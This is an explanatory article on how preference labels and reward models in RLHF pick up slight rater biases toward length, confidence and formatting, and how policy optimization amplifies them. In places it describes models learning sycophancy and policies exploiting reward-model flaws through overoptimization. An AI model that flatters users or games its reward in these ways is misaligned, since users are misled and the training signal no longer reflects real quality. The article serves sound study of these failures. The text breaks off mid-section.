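# How Policy Optimization Amplifies Small Stylistic Biases in Preference Labels

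## From a rater's choice to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these picks and gives any answer a score. Further training then shifts the language model toward answers that score higher. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places it between instruction tuning, where a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Lambert describes the RLHF stage as largely about style.

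Models trained this way also pick up stylistic preferences that nobody meant to teach. Raters slightly favour answers that are longer, better formatted or more confident in tone, even when the other answer is just as good. After training, the favoured trait can become much more common in the model's answers than the raters' slight preference alone would suggest, an effect called amplification.

### One prompt, two answers

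In one example, Lambert gives two replies to a user who asks how to sleep better. The plain one is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no caffeine late in the day and a dark, quiet bedroom. The richer one has headings, numbered steps, bullet points and a closing rule of thumb, but it also contains more advice, so a rater who picks it may be picking the better answer. In a clean comparison, answer A gives the plain reply's three pieces of advice as a bulleted list with bold key words, and answer B gives them in one sentence.

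A rater compares two answers and chooses one. The preference label records the choice but not the reason for it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe hiring about 40 contractors to produce these labels for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training recipe Lambert treats as canonical. The contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. In many of today's open datasets, a strong language model chooses instead of a person.

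The next stage turns these labels into a number for any answer. Developers take a language model, usually the instruction-tuned one, and fit it with a final layer that outputs a single score, the reward. This is the reward model. To connect scores with choices, they normally assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Under it, the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

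P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ converts the difference between two rewards into the probability p that a rater chooses A over B, and equal rewards give 50%. Solving for the difference gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the log odds of the choice. If raters choose the list 55% of the time, the rewards differ by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. A 60% preference corresponds to a difference of 0.41, and a 75% preference to 1.10. Near 50%, each additional percentage point increases the difference by about 0.04.

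Training finds this difference by minimizing the loss on each label, −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which shrinks as the chosen answer's reward rises relative to the rejected answer's. Each label for the list increases the difference and each label for the sentence decreases it, but a label has less effect when the model already gives that choice a high probability. If 55 labels favour the list and 45 favour the sentence, these effects balance when the model predicts a 55% chance that a rater picks the list. The reward gap for a trait is the difference in average reward, over many prompts, between answers with the trait and answers without it. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction, so only differences matter.

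In the last stage the language model becomes the policy, a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. Before this stage it is the base policy. Policy optimization changes it to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y an answer drawn from the policy π, and π₀ the base policy. The first term is expected reward. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's answers, of ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). It is zero if nothing has changed. Suppose the base policy formats its sleep advice as a list half the time and the optimized policy does so 90% of the time, with no other change. The divergence is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

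The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and its scores are most reliable for answers like those the raters compared. A policy that strays far from such answers can keep gaining reward while its true quality stalls or falls. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit this overoptimization. Lambert also stresses how much ability the model already has at the start, which is another reason to keep it from drifting. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, so 1/β measures optimization strength. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) instead puts 1/β in front of the penalty, so there a larger β means stronger optimization.

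This penalty depends on how far the policy moves but not on the direction, so it penalizes a shift toward lists as much as an equally large shift toward accuracy.

### Four ways to use the preferences

InstructGPT was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes an answer, and the reward model scores the whole answer. Another network, the value model, predicts the final score at each token (a word or piece of a word). The outcome minus the prediction is called the advantage. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. It also clips each update, so that a token's probability gets no further push once it has moved a set fraction in the favoured direction. The KL penalty is subtracted from the reward at each token.

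Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced it, sampled 64 answers to each question and calculated each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. Because of the division, a small reward gap can have as much effect as a large one. If half the answers in a group are lists, half are plain sentences and they differ in no other way, a reward gap of 0.20 produces advantages of +1 and −1, and so does a gap of 0.02. Answers in real groups also vary in quality, which weakens the effect. GRPO puts the KL penalty directly into the training loss, though Lambert notes that many adaptations for reasoning tasks switch it off. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using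 GRPO beyond mathematics, on a general-purpose model, and credits it with bringing that model closer to human preferences.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model or newly sampled answers. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the base policy. The quantity β · [ln(π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)) − ln(π(B|x)/π₀(B|x))] replaces the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula, so a 55% preference still corresponds to 0.20. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports that carefully tuned PPO can outperform DPO. Lambert agrees that DPO performs slightly worse, but says developers of leading models still use it widely because it is much simpler.

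Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the base policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest reward, without changing the model's weights. With n = 1, this is the same as sampling from the base policy. Increasing n optimizes the reward more strongly, as increasing 1/β does in training. Some researchers, including Shapira and colleagues, also call this rejection sampling, but Lambert uses that name only for a training method in which developers fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answers.

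### Length, confidence and polish

A stylistic trait is a feature of a response's form that can change without making the content better or worse. Length is the easiest to measure. Adding an opening sentence about how sleep matters for health and a closing summary of the three tips would make the sleep advice longer, but the user would learn nothing more.

Confidence means few hedges and an assertive tone. "Avoid caffeine after lunch" is more confident than "you might perhaps consider avoiding caffeine after lunch", but the advice is the same. A hedge sometimes carries information, though. If the evidence for a remedy is weak, "may help" is more accurate than "will help", so the two answers differ in content as well as style.

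Polish covers lists, headings, bold text and fluent stock phrasing such as "here are some practical tips". Polished answers are often long too, as in Lambert's richer sleep answer. The traits can also occur separately. Ouyang and colleagues list long, hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's remaining faults, and these answers are long but not confident.

A rater who finds a list easier to follow has a real reason to choose it, since Lambert argues that the way an answer presents information is crucial to how people learn it. The label tilt therefore applies only when two answers are equally good, counting everything that helps the user, including formatting. It is the number of percentage points above 50% by which raters favor the answer with a given trait. In the running example, the tilt toward lists is five percentage points. Measuring it on real data is harder because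 someone first has to establish that the two answers are equally good.

### A tilt does not average out

Raters also misread, lose patience or click the wrong button. These random errors favour no trait, so they cancel out over many labels, but a tilt becomes clearer as labels accumulate. For example, raters might compare pairs of equally good answers, one formatted as a list and one not. Over 100 labels, chance alone moves the list's share of choices by about five points either way, so a five-point tilt is hard to tell from luck. Over 10,000 labels, chance moves the share by only about half a point, so the same tilt is easy to detect. A reward model with enough data will therefore tend to learn it.

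Agreement between raters, the usual check on label quality, would barely reveal a small shared bias toward lists. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and figures like this serve as evidence of careful work. But two raters who each independently choose the list 55% of the time agree on 50.5% of pairs of equally good responses (0.55² + 0.45²), compared with 50% for two unbiased raters, so if anything the shared bias makes the labels look slightly more reliable.

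So the tilt is small in the reward model. A reward gap of 0.20 is less than a fifth of the 1.10 gap that corresponds to raters choosing one response three times in four. A policy that imitated the raters' choices between such pairs would pick the list 55% of the time. Trained policies can have a much stronger bias, and Lambert includes length bias among the unexpected challenges of RLHF. Shapira and colleagues, who study sycophancy (a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief), argue that optimization can amplify a bias in this way but cannot create one, so the bias must originate in the learned reward.

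A slight preference among raters can become a habit in most of a model's answers because the training objective includes expected reward but no term for matching the raters' 55% preference for lists. Wherever the reward model has learned this preference, it always scores a list above an otherwise identical sentence.

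## How far raters lean toward length, confidence and polish

Pairs of equally good answers are hard to find, so researchers mostly use a cruder measure than the label tilt. They count how often raters chose the answer with the trait in ordinary preference data, where the two answers also differ in content.

### Longer answers win a little more often

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested a rule that picks the longer answer without considering the text. On three public datasets, the rule matched the label in 55.7% of pairs from WebGPT, 59.6% from Stack Exchange and 63.1% from RLCD.

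Only some of these labels come from raters. WebGPT holds about 19,600 examples in which people compared long answers to open-ended questions. The Stack Exchange labels come from upvotes on answers to technical questions, and the answer with more votes counts as preferred, whether or not any voter read both. In RLCD, a language model writes one answer under a prompt with an addition such as "generate unhelpful outputs" and another under a different prompt, and the second counts as preferred without anyone comparing them. The 63.1% therefore reflects how a model writes when told to be unhelpful. A reward model trained on RLCD will still learn from the difference, but 55.7% is the figure to use for what people prefer when they compare two answers, and it is close to the 55% in the running example.

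In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) counted words and compared human labels with labels from GPT-4, an OpenAI model that many developers have used as a judge.

| Dataset | Who chose | Average words, preferred / rejected | Answers with an exclamation mark, preferred / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS Arena | Website users | 192 / 160 | 18.5% / 15.8% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4, one overall choice | 325 / 239 | 23.3% / 21.8% |
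| UltraFeedback | GPT-4, four separate criteria | 198 / 175 | 22.5% / 24.0% |

The LMSYS votes come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. The answers they preferred were a fifth longer. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark where GPT-4 compares each model's answer with one of its own, the preferred answers were more than a third longer. GPT-4 also labelled UltraFeedback, but the difference there was only 13%, less than among the human voters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the instructions explain the smaller difference. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, and the answer with the higher average was preferred. The prompts and the competing models also differ between the datasets, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the judge.

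*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) offers better evidence that the machine judge favors long answers more than people do. The paper fits a regression to the judge's choices, with the length difference as one input, then sets that difference to zero to predict what the judge would have preferred at equal length. This correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena voters also prefer longer answers, so if the judge's preference had been only as strong as theirs, removing it should have lowered the correlation.

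In newer datasets, the labeller is often a reward model. *PIKA* (2025), which presents a synthetic training set, examines 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The reward model picked the longest candidate for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance, and chosen answers were 7.5% longer than rejected ones. The paper concludes that length is not the dominant factor. That is probably right, but a weaker preference for length can still matter.

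### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to vary the tone of five models' answers. One instruction was to be cautious and uncertain, another to be authoritative and persuasive. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of each answer from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answer sounded. Quality and assertiveness ratings were positively correlated (0.68), and the cautious answers received the lowest quality scores.

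The three researchers also checked a subset of the answers for errors themselves. Among answers written under the authoritative instruction, they found factual errors in 24.6%, while the crowdworkers marked errors in 2.2%. The figures were 20.3% and 4.3% with no instruction about tone, and 12.5% and 7.1% under the cautious instruction. The crowdworkers therefore marked errors at more than half the researchers' rate when answers sounded unsure, but at less than a tenth of it when answers sounded authoritative. The gap is large, though Hosking and colleagues do not claim that their own checks were free of bias.

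These results do not strictly measure how far labels lean toward confidence. The cautious instruction told the models to write as if they did not know the topic. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter. Some of the low scores were probably deserved, and Hosking and colleagues leave open whether an assertive tone raises the score or good answers sound more assertive. Still, the experiment identifies one way tone could affect a label, since raters cannot mark an answer down for errors they overlook.

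The Arena votes show a similar but weaker pattern. Zhang and colleagues found an affirmative tone, which is related to confidence but not the same, in 7.3% of preferred answers and 6.5% of rejected ones. Since every pair has one preferred and one rejected answer, about 53% of the answers with that tone were preferred.

### Lists, bold text and exclamation marks

Zhang and colleagues report that Arena voters also favoured answers with bold text and lists, though generally less than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 favoured emojis and links too, but the human voters did not. Exclamation marks are an exception, since the gap in the table is wider for the human voters than for GPT-4.

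Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled test on GPT-4 Turbo, though not on people. For each feature, they took 200 answers that had it and removed it, changing nothing else. An unbiased judge should prefer each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs, the list in about 76%, the exclamation mark in 80.5% and the affirmative tone in 88.75%, with ties counting as half. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 76% preference for lists corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.1, compared with 0.20 in the running example. Feuer et al. (2025) also report in *Style Outweighs Substance* that language-model judges prioritize style over factuality and safety.

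A bias can look much weaker in ordinary data than in clean pairs. In the AlpacaEval labels, only about 52% of the answers with an exclamation mark won, but a judge from the same family chose the answer with the mark in 80.5% of the clean pairs. Part of the reason is that in many ordinary pairs both answers have the feature, or neither does. Differences in content also obscure the bias. Suppose a list adds 0.20 to an answer's reward, and the two answers differ in quality by 2, with the list in the better answer half the time. The answer with the list wins 90% of the pairs where it is better and 14% of the pairs where it is worse, or 52% overall. If the two answers were equally good, it would win 55%.

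For human voters, the most direct attempt to separate style from content comes from Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024). The usual way to rank models from votes is to fit the Bradley-Terry model with one strength, s, for each model. Style control adds a term for the difference in form:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ · (style of A − style of B))

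Here "style" means length and Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. The ranking changed, and Li and colleagues call the effect of style on the leaderboard strong. If voters ignored style, γ would be close to zero and the ranking would barely change. Li and colleagues had started by asking why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low.

In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the Chatbot Arena team later extended its method to include the number of emojis and sentiment, rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a separate ranking based on user votes that corrects for length, Markdown and the time an answer takes to load.

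However, γ also differs from the label tilt, because the regression controls for each model's average quality but not for the quality of a particular answer. When a model has more to say on one question than on another, its answer may be both longer and better, and γ then includes some of the effect of quality. Arena (formerly LMArena) gives a similar warning about its sentiment analysis, since the data are observational and positive answers may also tend to be better.

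### What a rater can see at a glance

A rater can see an answer's length and layout before reading a word, but checking a single claim can take minutes. Hosking and colleagues paid raters £0.30 to rate a pair of answers and £0.60 to mark the errors in one answer, and they report median pay of over £13 an hour. At that rate, a typical rater spent less than a minute and a half on a pair and less than three minutes marking errors, though the instructions for that second task asked raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

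Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer written for a different prompt. The raters were paying attention, and scored it below its rival more than 97% of the time. But they also marked it as containing more factual errors, even though an irrelevant answer is no less true than a relevant one. The researchers suspect that raters form an early impression of the whole answer, which then affects how they judge specific aspects of it.

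Overall quality scores mostly followed easily spotted faults. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misreadings of the request lowered it much less. On an agreement scale where 1 is perfect, raters reached 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal and 0.64 on whether it was factually wrong.

In the same study, people who had just checked for errors gave overall ratings that followed those errors more closely than the ratings of people who had not. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance* (2025), had crowdworkers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors scored better than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. When Wu and Aji replaced the single verdict with a separate score for each dimension, the language models' judgements improved, particularly on factual accuracy, but the crowdworkers' did not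 improve significantly. One plausible reason is that a separate accuracy score does not help raters who have no time to find the errors.

### Fatigue, pay and the rater's state

The studies above do not test whether tired, rushed or badly paid raters rely more on visible cues, though this seems plausible. Hosking and colleagues did not compare rates of pay or time limits, so their results cannot show whether better-paid or slower raters would have caught more errors. They suggest using trained and suitably rewarded raters as a partial remedy, but they did not try it.

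In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that raters' working conditions bias their labels. They propose an audit design but report no rater data. In their model, a fraction f of labels comes from raters under strain, and the strain raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ. The pooled preference then shifts by f · δ. With illustrative values of f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a 50% preference becomes 53% and the fitted reward difference grows by about 0.12.

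By the same formula, a five-point tilt toward length could mean that every rater leans by five points, or that a fifth of the labels come from raters who lean by 25 points while the rest do not lean at all. The pooled labels look the same in both cases, but in the second a developer could remove the tilt by finding and discarding that fifth of the labels.

Shared working conditions also make a bias harder to detect. Raters at one vendor may have the same schedule and see similar material, so their judgements are not fully independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction from survey statistics, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of a group and ρ the correlation within it. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters giving one label each provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. Chance then moves a 50% share by about seven points either way, instead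 of 1.6, so a three-point bias cannot be distinguished from chance, even though it remains in the labels at full size.

The audit has two parts, one that needs company records and one that outsiders can run. With the records, an auditor would check whether preferences drift during a session or as raters see more distressing material, after controlling for prompt topic, model version and changes in the instructions. If preferences stayed stable, the hypothesis would lose support. The public part gives 200 prompts, a quarter of them neutral, to three successive training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model. It tests whether the proposed style measures are reliable. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that it cannot show that raters' strain caused any difference.

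They expect strained raters to reward immediate, unconditional emotional validation on prompts about distress. They describe such responses as having few hedges, but not as being longer. Most of their evidence about strain comes from content moderation, where workers see violent and abusive material, and they say that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. A link from fatigue to longer answers is therefore conjecture. The test for drift would be easy to apply to length. A company with timestamps could compare how often raters prefer the longer answer in the first and last hours of a shift.

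### When longer is better

The main objection to calling any of this a bias is that longer answers often contain more information. If one reply gives three good tips on sleep and another gives five, a rater who picks the longer reply has made no mistake. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until repetition became a problem, which is roughly what one would expect if raters want information and dislike padding. Even *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove length bias, leaves open whether human preference is independent of length and points out that users sometimes ask for detail.

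The raw figures don't rule this out. If raters ignored length and picked the better answer 75% of the time, and the longer answer was better in 61% of pairs, the longer answer would win about 55.5% of the time. That is almost exactly the WebGPT result, without any tilt toward length. The true tilt in WebGPT could therefore be smaller than 5.7 points. It could also be larger, because differences in quality hide part of a tilt.

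Bu, Huo and colleagues argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025) that the right length depends on the question. They say that someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old usually wants detail, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct answer. They call prompts of the first kind length-sensitive. In their experiments, however, they label a pair of WebGPT answers length-neutral if the shorter one won and length-sensitive otherwise. The length-sensitive group can therefore include both pairs where the rater needed the detail and pairs where the rater fell for padding, so the split cannot show that raters were right to prefer longer answers.

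Their comparison of online forums is more informative. The correlation between people's ratings and answer length differed among forums on academic life, cooking, baking and legal advice. This might be because some kinds of question need longer answers than others, since a general preference for long text would not obviously produce such differences. Bu and colleagues also report that two existing methods of suppressing length made reward models less accurate at predicting human choices. This is weaker evidence, because the choices used for scoring contain the same lean toward length, so accuracy would fall whether or not the lean was justified.

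In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) make the disagreement more precise by defining spurious features. A feature is spurious if an answer's expected true quality does not depend on it once the prompt and the answer's other measured features are fixed. Padding meets this definition, but length in general may not, because it is often a proxy for information that nobody has measured separately. Lamparth and colleagues add that preference data alone cannot fully determine which features cause an answer to be good.

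In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate pairs of responses designed to separate content quality from verbosity, and use them to train reward models. Showing human raters pairs with the same content at different lengths would directly measure how much their labels favor length.

The preference for length is probably only partly justified. A desire for information alone can't easily explain why Wu and Aji's raters scored false answers above answers that were too short. Zhang and colleagues argue that even a format preference people really hold can cause problems in training if developers do nothing about it, because a model can change its format more easily than it can improve its content.

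## How a reward model learns a stylistic preference from labels

A five-point tilt toward longer answers can come from raters who judge mostly on merit. Suppose a rater makes nine choices in ten on merit and the tenth on length alone. When two answers are equally good, the choices on merit split evenly and the rest go to the longer answer, so it wins 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gives the longer answer a reward advantage of 0.20. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of this advantage more precise but does not remove it.

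Random label errors, by contrast, shrink small reward differences by about the same factor whether they come from style or quality. If raters flip a fraction ε of their choices at random, an answer that would have won with probability p wins with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), so its distance from 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. Near 50%, the reward difference is about four times that distance, so it shrinks by about the same factor. With ε = 10%, a 55% preference for length becomes 54%, and the reward difference falls from 0.20 to 0.16. A 60% preference for a slightly better answer becomes 58%, and the difference falls from 0.41 to 0.32. Length is still worth about half as much as quality.

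The reward difference shrinks by 20% only when raters' preferences are close to 50%. If raters would pick a much better answer 95% of the time, the same error rate lowers this to 86% and reduces the reward difference from 2.94 to 1.82, a fall of 38%. Random error cannot create a preference for length, but it shrinks large differences in quality by a larger proportion than small differences in style.

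### From many comparisons to one reward gap

How strongly raters prefer a list depends on which list they see and what they compare it with. Shapira and colleagues combine such comparisons into one number for each prompt. They use only mixed pairs, in which one answer has the trait and the other lacks it:

B(x) = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

Here P is the probability that raters prefer the answer with the trait, and the average is over the answers the base policy would give to prompt x. In the paper, the trait is agreement with a user's false belief. The derivation requires only that every answer either has the trait or lacks it, so it also applies when the trait is the use of lists.

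If the Bradley-Terry model describes raters exactly, the log odds for each pair equal the difference between the two rewards. Averaging these differences over all mixed pairs gives the average reward with the trait minus the average without it, which is the reward gap for that prompt. With unlimited labels and a reward model flexible enough to fit them, the reward gap is therefore positive whenever B(x) is positive.

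The win rate of answers with the trait is a less reliable guide to the reward model's preference than their average log odds of winning. Suppose 90% of lists each beat the plain answers 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so garbled that they win only 1% of the time. Lists win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model scores them lower on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that this reversal can happen no matter how close the overall win rate is to 100%.

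The sign of B(x) can also mislead when the Bradley-Terry model does not fit. That model requires log odds to add up, so the odds for A against B and for B against C determine the odds for A against C. Shapira and colleagues construct four answers whose preferences break this rule. B(x) is 0.32, yet the best-fitting rewards have a gap of −0.07. They also prove a lower bound:

reward gap ≥ B(x) − e / (δ(1 − δ))

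where e is the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities on mixed pairs, and all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If B(x) is 0.20 and the probabilities lie between 20% and 80%, the bound guarantees a positive gap only when the average error is below 3.2 percentage points. A small tilt leaves little room for error, although the gap may still be positive when the guarantee fails.

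Even the rater who makes one choice in ten on length departs from the Bradley-Terry model. When two answers are equally good, the longer one wins 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward of 0.20 for length. When choices on merit would favour the better answer 95% of the time, that answer wins 95.5% of the time if it is longer and 85.5% if it is shorter, which corresponds to a reward of about 0.64 for length. No single reward for length fits both cases, so the fitted value depends on the mix of pairs in the data.

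Reward gaps also vary from prompt to prompt. Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Three public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers caution that they used different instructions for the two kinds of response, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for an assertive or encouraging tone.

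### Length in the reward

A reward model can rely on style more than its labels warrant. Singhal and colleagues generated eight answers to each prompt and calculated the correlation between length and reward. On WebGPT, where raters preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of comparisons, the correlation averaged 0.72, so length accounted for about half of the variation in reward among answers to the same prompt. The same reward model predicted only 61.5% of raters' choices correctly. The correlation was 0.55 on Stack Exchange, where accuracy was 70%, and 0.67 on RLCD, where accuracy was 80%.

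The correlation between length and reward depends partly on how much else the model has learned, so a high correlation does not prove that the model overvalues length. Suppose differences in length contribute a standard deviation of 0.2 to the reward, and unrelated differences in quality contribute a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is then about 0.20. If the model has learned so little about quality that it also contributes only 0.2, the correlation rises to 0.71, although an extra sentence still raises the reward by the same amount. The WebGPT model may be closer to this second case, since its accuracy is low. Answers sampled from one language model may also differ more in length than in quality, which would raise the correlation further.

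Length can also stand in for other traits. Lamparth and colleagues argue that reward models rely on several correlated features, and they name sycophancy and expressed confidence as the ones most likely to interact with a correction for length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training pairs by length, the correlation between length and reward disappeared on WebGPT but stayed at 0.62 on RLCD, so it does not come only from longer responses being preferred more often in the labels.

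### What the model learns first

Singhal and colleagues then looked for the source of the correlation in individual training pairs. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's reward from the preferred answer's reward after every pass through the data except the first, and used the average difference as a measure of the model's confidence. This average is positive when the model's ranking matches the label and negative when the ranking is reversed.

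Confidence stayed near zero for most pairs, and Singhal and colleagues conclude that reward models have trouble learning from most of the data. Small values are partly to be expected, though, since even a 60% preference corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.41. When the model was confidently right, the longer answer had usually won, and most of its confident errors came from favouring a longer answer that had lost. This pattern was strongest on WebGPT.

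The researchers suspected that a small set of easy pairs, in which length predicts the label, dominates training. They tested this by retraining on about half of the pairs, chosen for low confidence. The correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. It fell further on Stack Exchange, from 0.55 to 0.31, but accuracy there dropped by more than ten points. So easy pairs can explain only part of the correlation.

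In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) observed the learning process on a much larger scale, training reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, with votes as labels. Very early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where the longer answer had won but only 57% where the shorter answer had won. If the longer answer wins 60% of pairs, close to the rate in Singhal and colleagues' Stack Exchange data, the model picked the longer answer 0.6 × 82% + 0.4 × 43% = 66% of the time.

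With further training, accuracy held steady on pairs where the longer answer had won and rose slowly on pairs where the shorter answer had won. With more data and larger models, the model's choices correlated less with length, but still more than the votes did. More labels can therefore reduce a model's excess reliance on length, but they cannot remove the labels' own bias toward longer answers.

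Some of the remaining excess comes from counting only which answer scores higher and ignoring by how much, which can exaggerate a preference. For example, a reward model that matched a 55% preference for length exactly would score the longer of two equally good answers 0.20 higher every time. A count of winners would then show a 100% preference for length in the model, compared with 55% in the labels.

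Research on other neural networks suggests why a reward model might learn length early. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label (its predictivity) from how easily a network can extract and use it (its availability). It reports that networks can rely on an available feature more than its predictivity warrants, and that deeper networks do so more. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) describes an experiment in which a model preferred an easy feature with a predictivity of 0.8 to a difficult one with a predictivity of 0.9.

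Stylistic traits are easy to extract, whereas judging whether a claim is true requires knowledge of the subject. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several stylistic traits by counting characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold text. The two papers on feature learning did not study preference labels, so applying their results to reward models is an inference, but that inference fits the order of learning that Wang and colleagues observed.

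### How many labels it takes

Zhang and colleagues measured how a preference for formatting grew as they added biased labels to the data. They selected 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs in which the two answers' scores differed by more than 1.0. For the baseline, they deleted all samples containing the format they were testing. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had bold text or a list and the rejected answer was the same text without that formatting.

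They trained a reward model on each mixture, starting from Meta's open model Llama-3-8B, and later used some of these reward models to train policies. To test for bias, they reused the 200 format-only pairs from their GPT-4 Turbo test and counted how often each reward model scored the formatted version higher.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version scores higher | List version scores higher |
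|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% (about 1,000 pairs) | not tested alone | 79.5% |

The preference for lists appeared with the first 100 pairs and then grew slowly, while the preference for bold text rose most between 250 and 500 pairs. With 200 test pairs, chance can move a result by about three points either way, so the last two figures for lists are too close to distinguish. The baseline's 57.5% for bold text is probably a real preference, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the later increases.

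These results show how few labels can create a bias, but not how a five-point tilt affects a reward model. The format won in every added pair, so the tilt was 50 points. The two answers in each pair differed only in format, which made the cue unusually clean, and the baseline data contained no examples to counteract it. In ordinary data with a five-point tilt, the opposing labels keep the reward difference at 0.20. When every label agrees, the difference keeps growing as long as training continues. Zhang and colleagues also built the test pairs the same way as the added pairs, so the experiment tested the bias where it was most likely to appear.

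Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on FsfairX-Llama-3-8B, a more natural comparison because this reward model was trained on ordinary data, a collection of 700,000 pairs from open datasets. They also counted traits in that collection, so its labels can be compared directly with the model's rewards.

| Trait | Answers with the trait that won in the labels | Version with the trait scores higher |
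|---|---|---|
| Exclamation mark | 49.2% | 28.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 51.8% | 59.5% |
| Link | 53.2% | 64.5% |

For all three traits, the model prefers the same style as the labels, but its rate is further from 50%. These figures cannot show how much the model itself added to the preference, because differences in content hide part of the preference in the labels and counting winners exaggerates the preference in the model. They do show that a nearly even split in the labels can accompany a consistent preference in the reward.

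### Style bias in current reward models

Recent benchmarks test whether a reward model still picks the better answer when the worse one is longer or more heavily formatted. In RM-Bench, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes it, a language model rewrites each answer to give three versions: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown. The benchmark then pairs every version of the correct answer with every version of the incorrect one. The correct answer has the richer style in easy pairs, and the incorrect answer has it in hard pairs. A reward model that judges content should do well on both, while one that relies on length or formatting does well only on the easy pairs. *BiasReducer* (2026) adds a test based on Chatbot Arena votes, using cases where people preferred the shorter or less formatted answer.

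*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with people on the same pairs of answers. GPT-4o rewrote answers to strengthen one trait, such as jargon or list formatting, and then rewrote them again to produce versions without it. For each trait, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The reward models were all trained on Skywork, a widely used collection of preference data.

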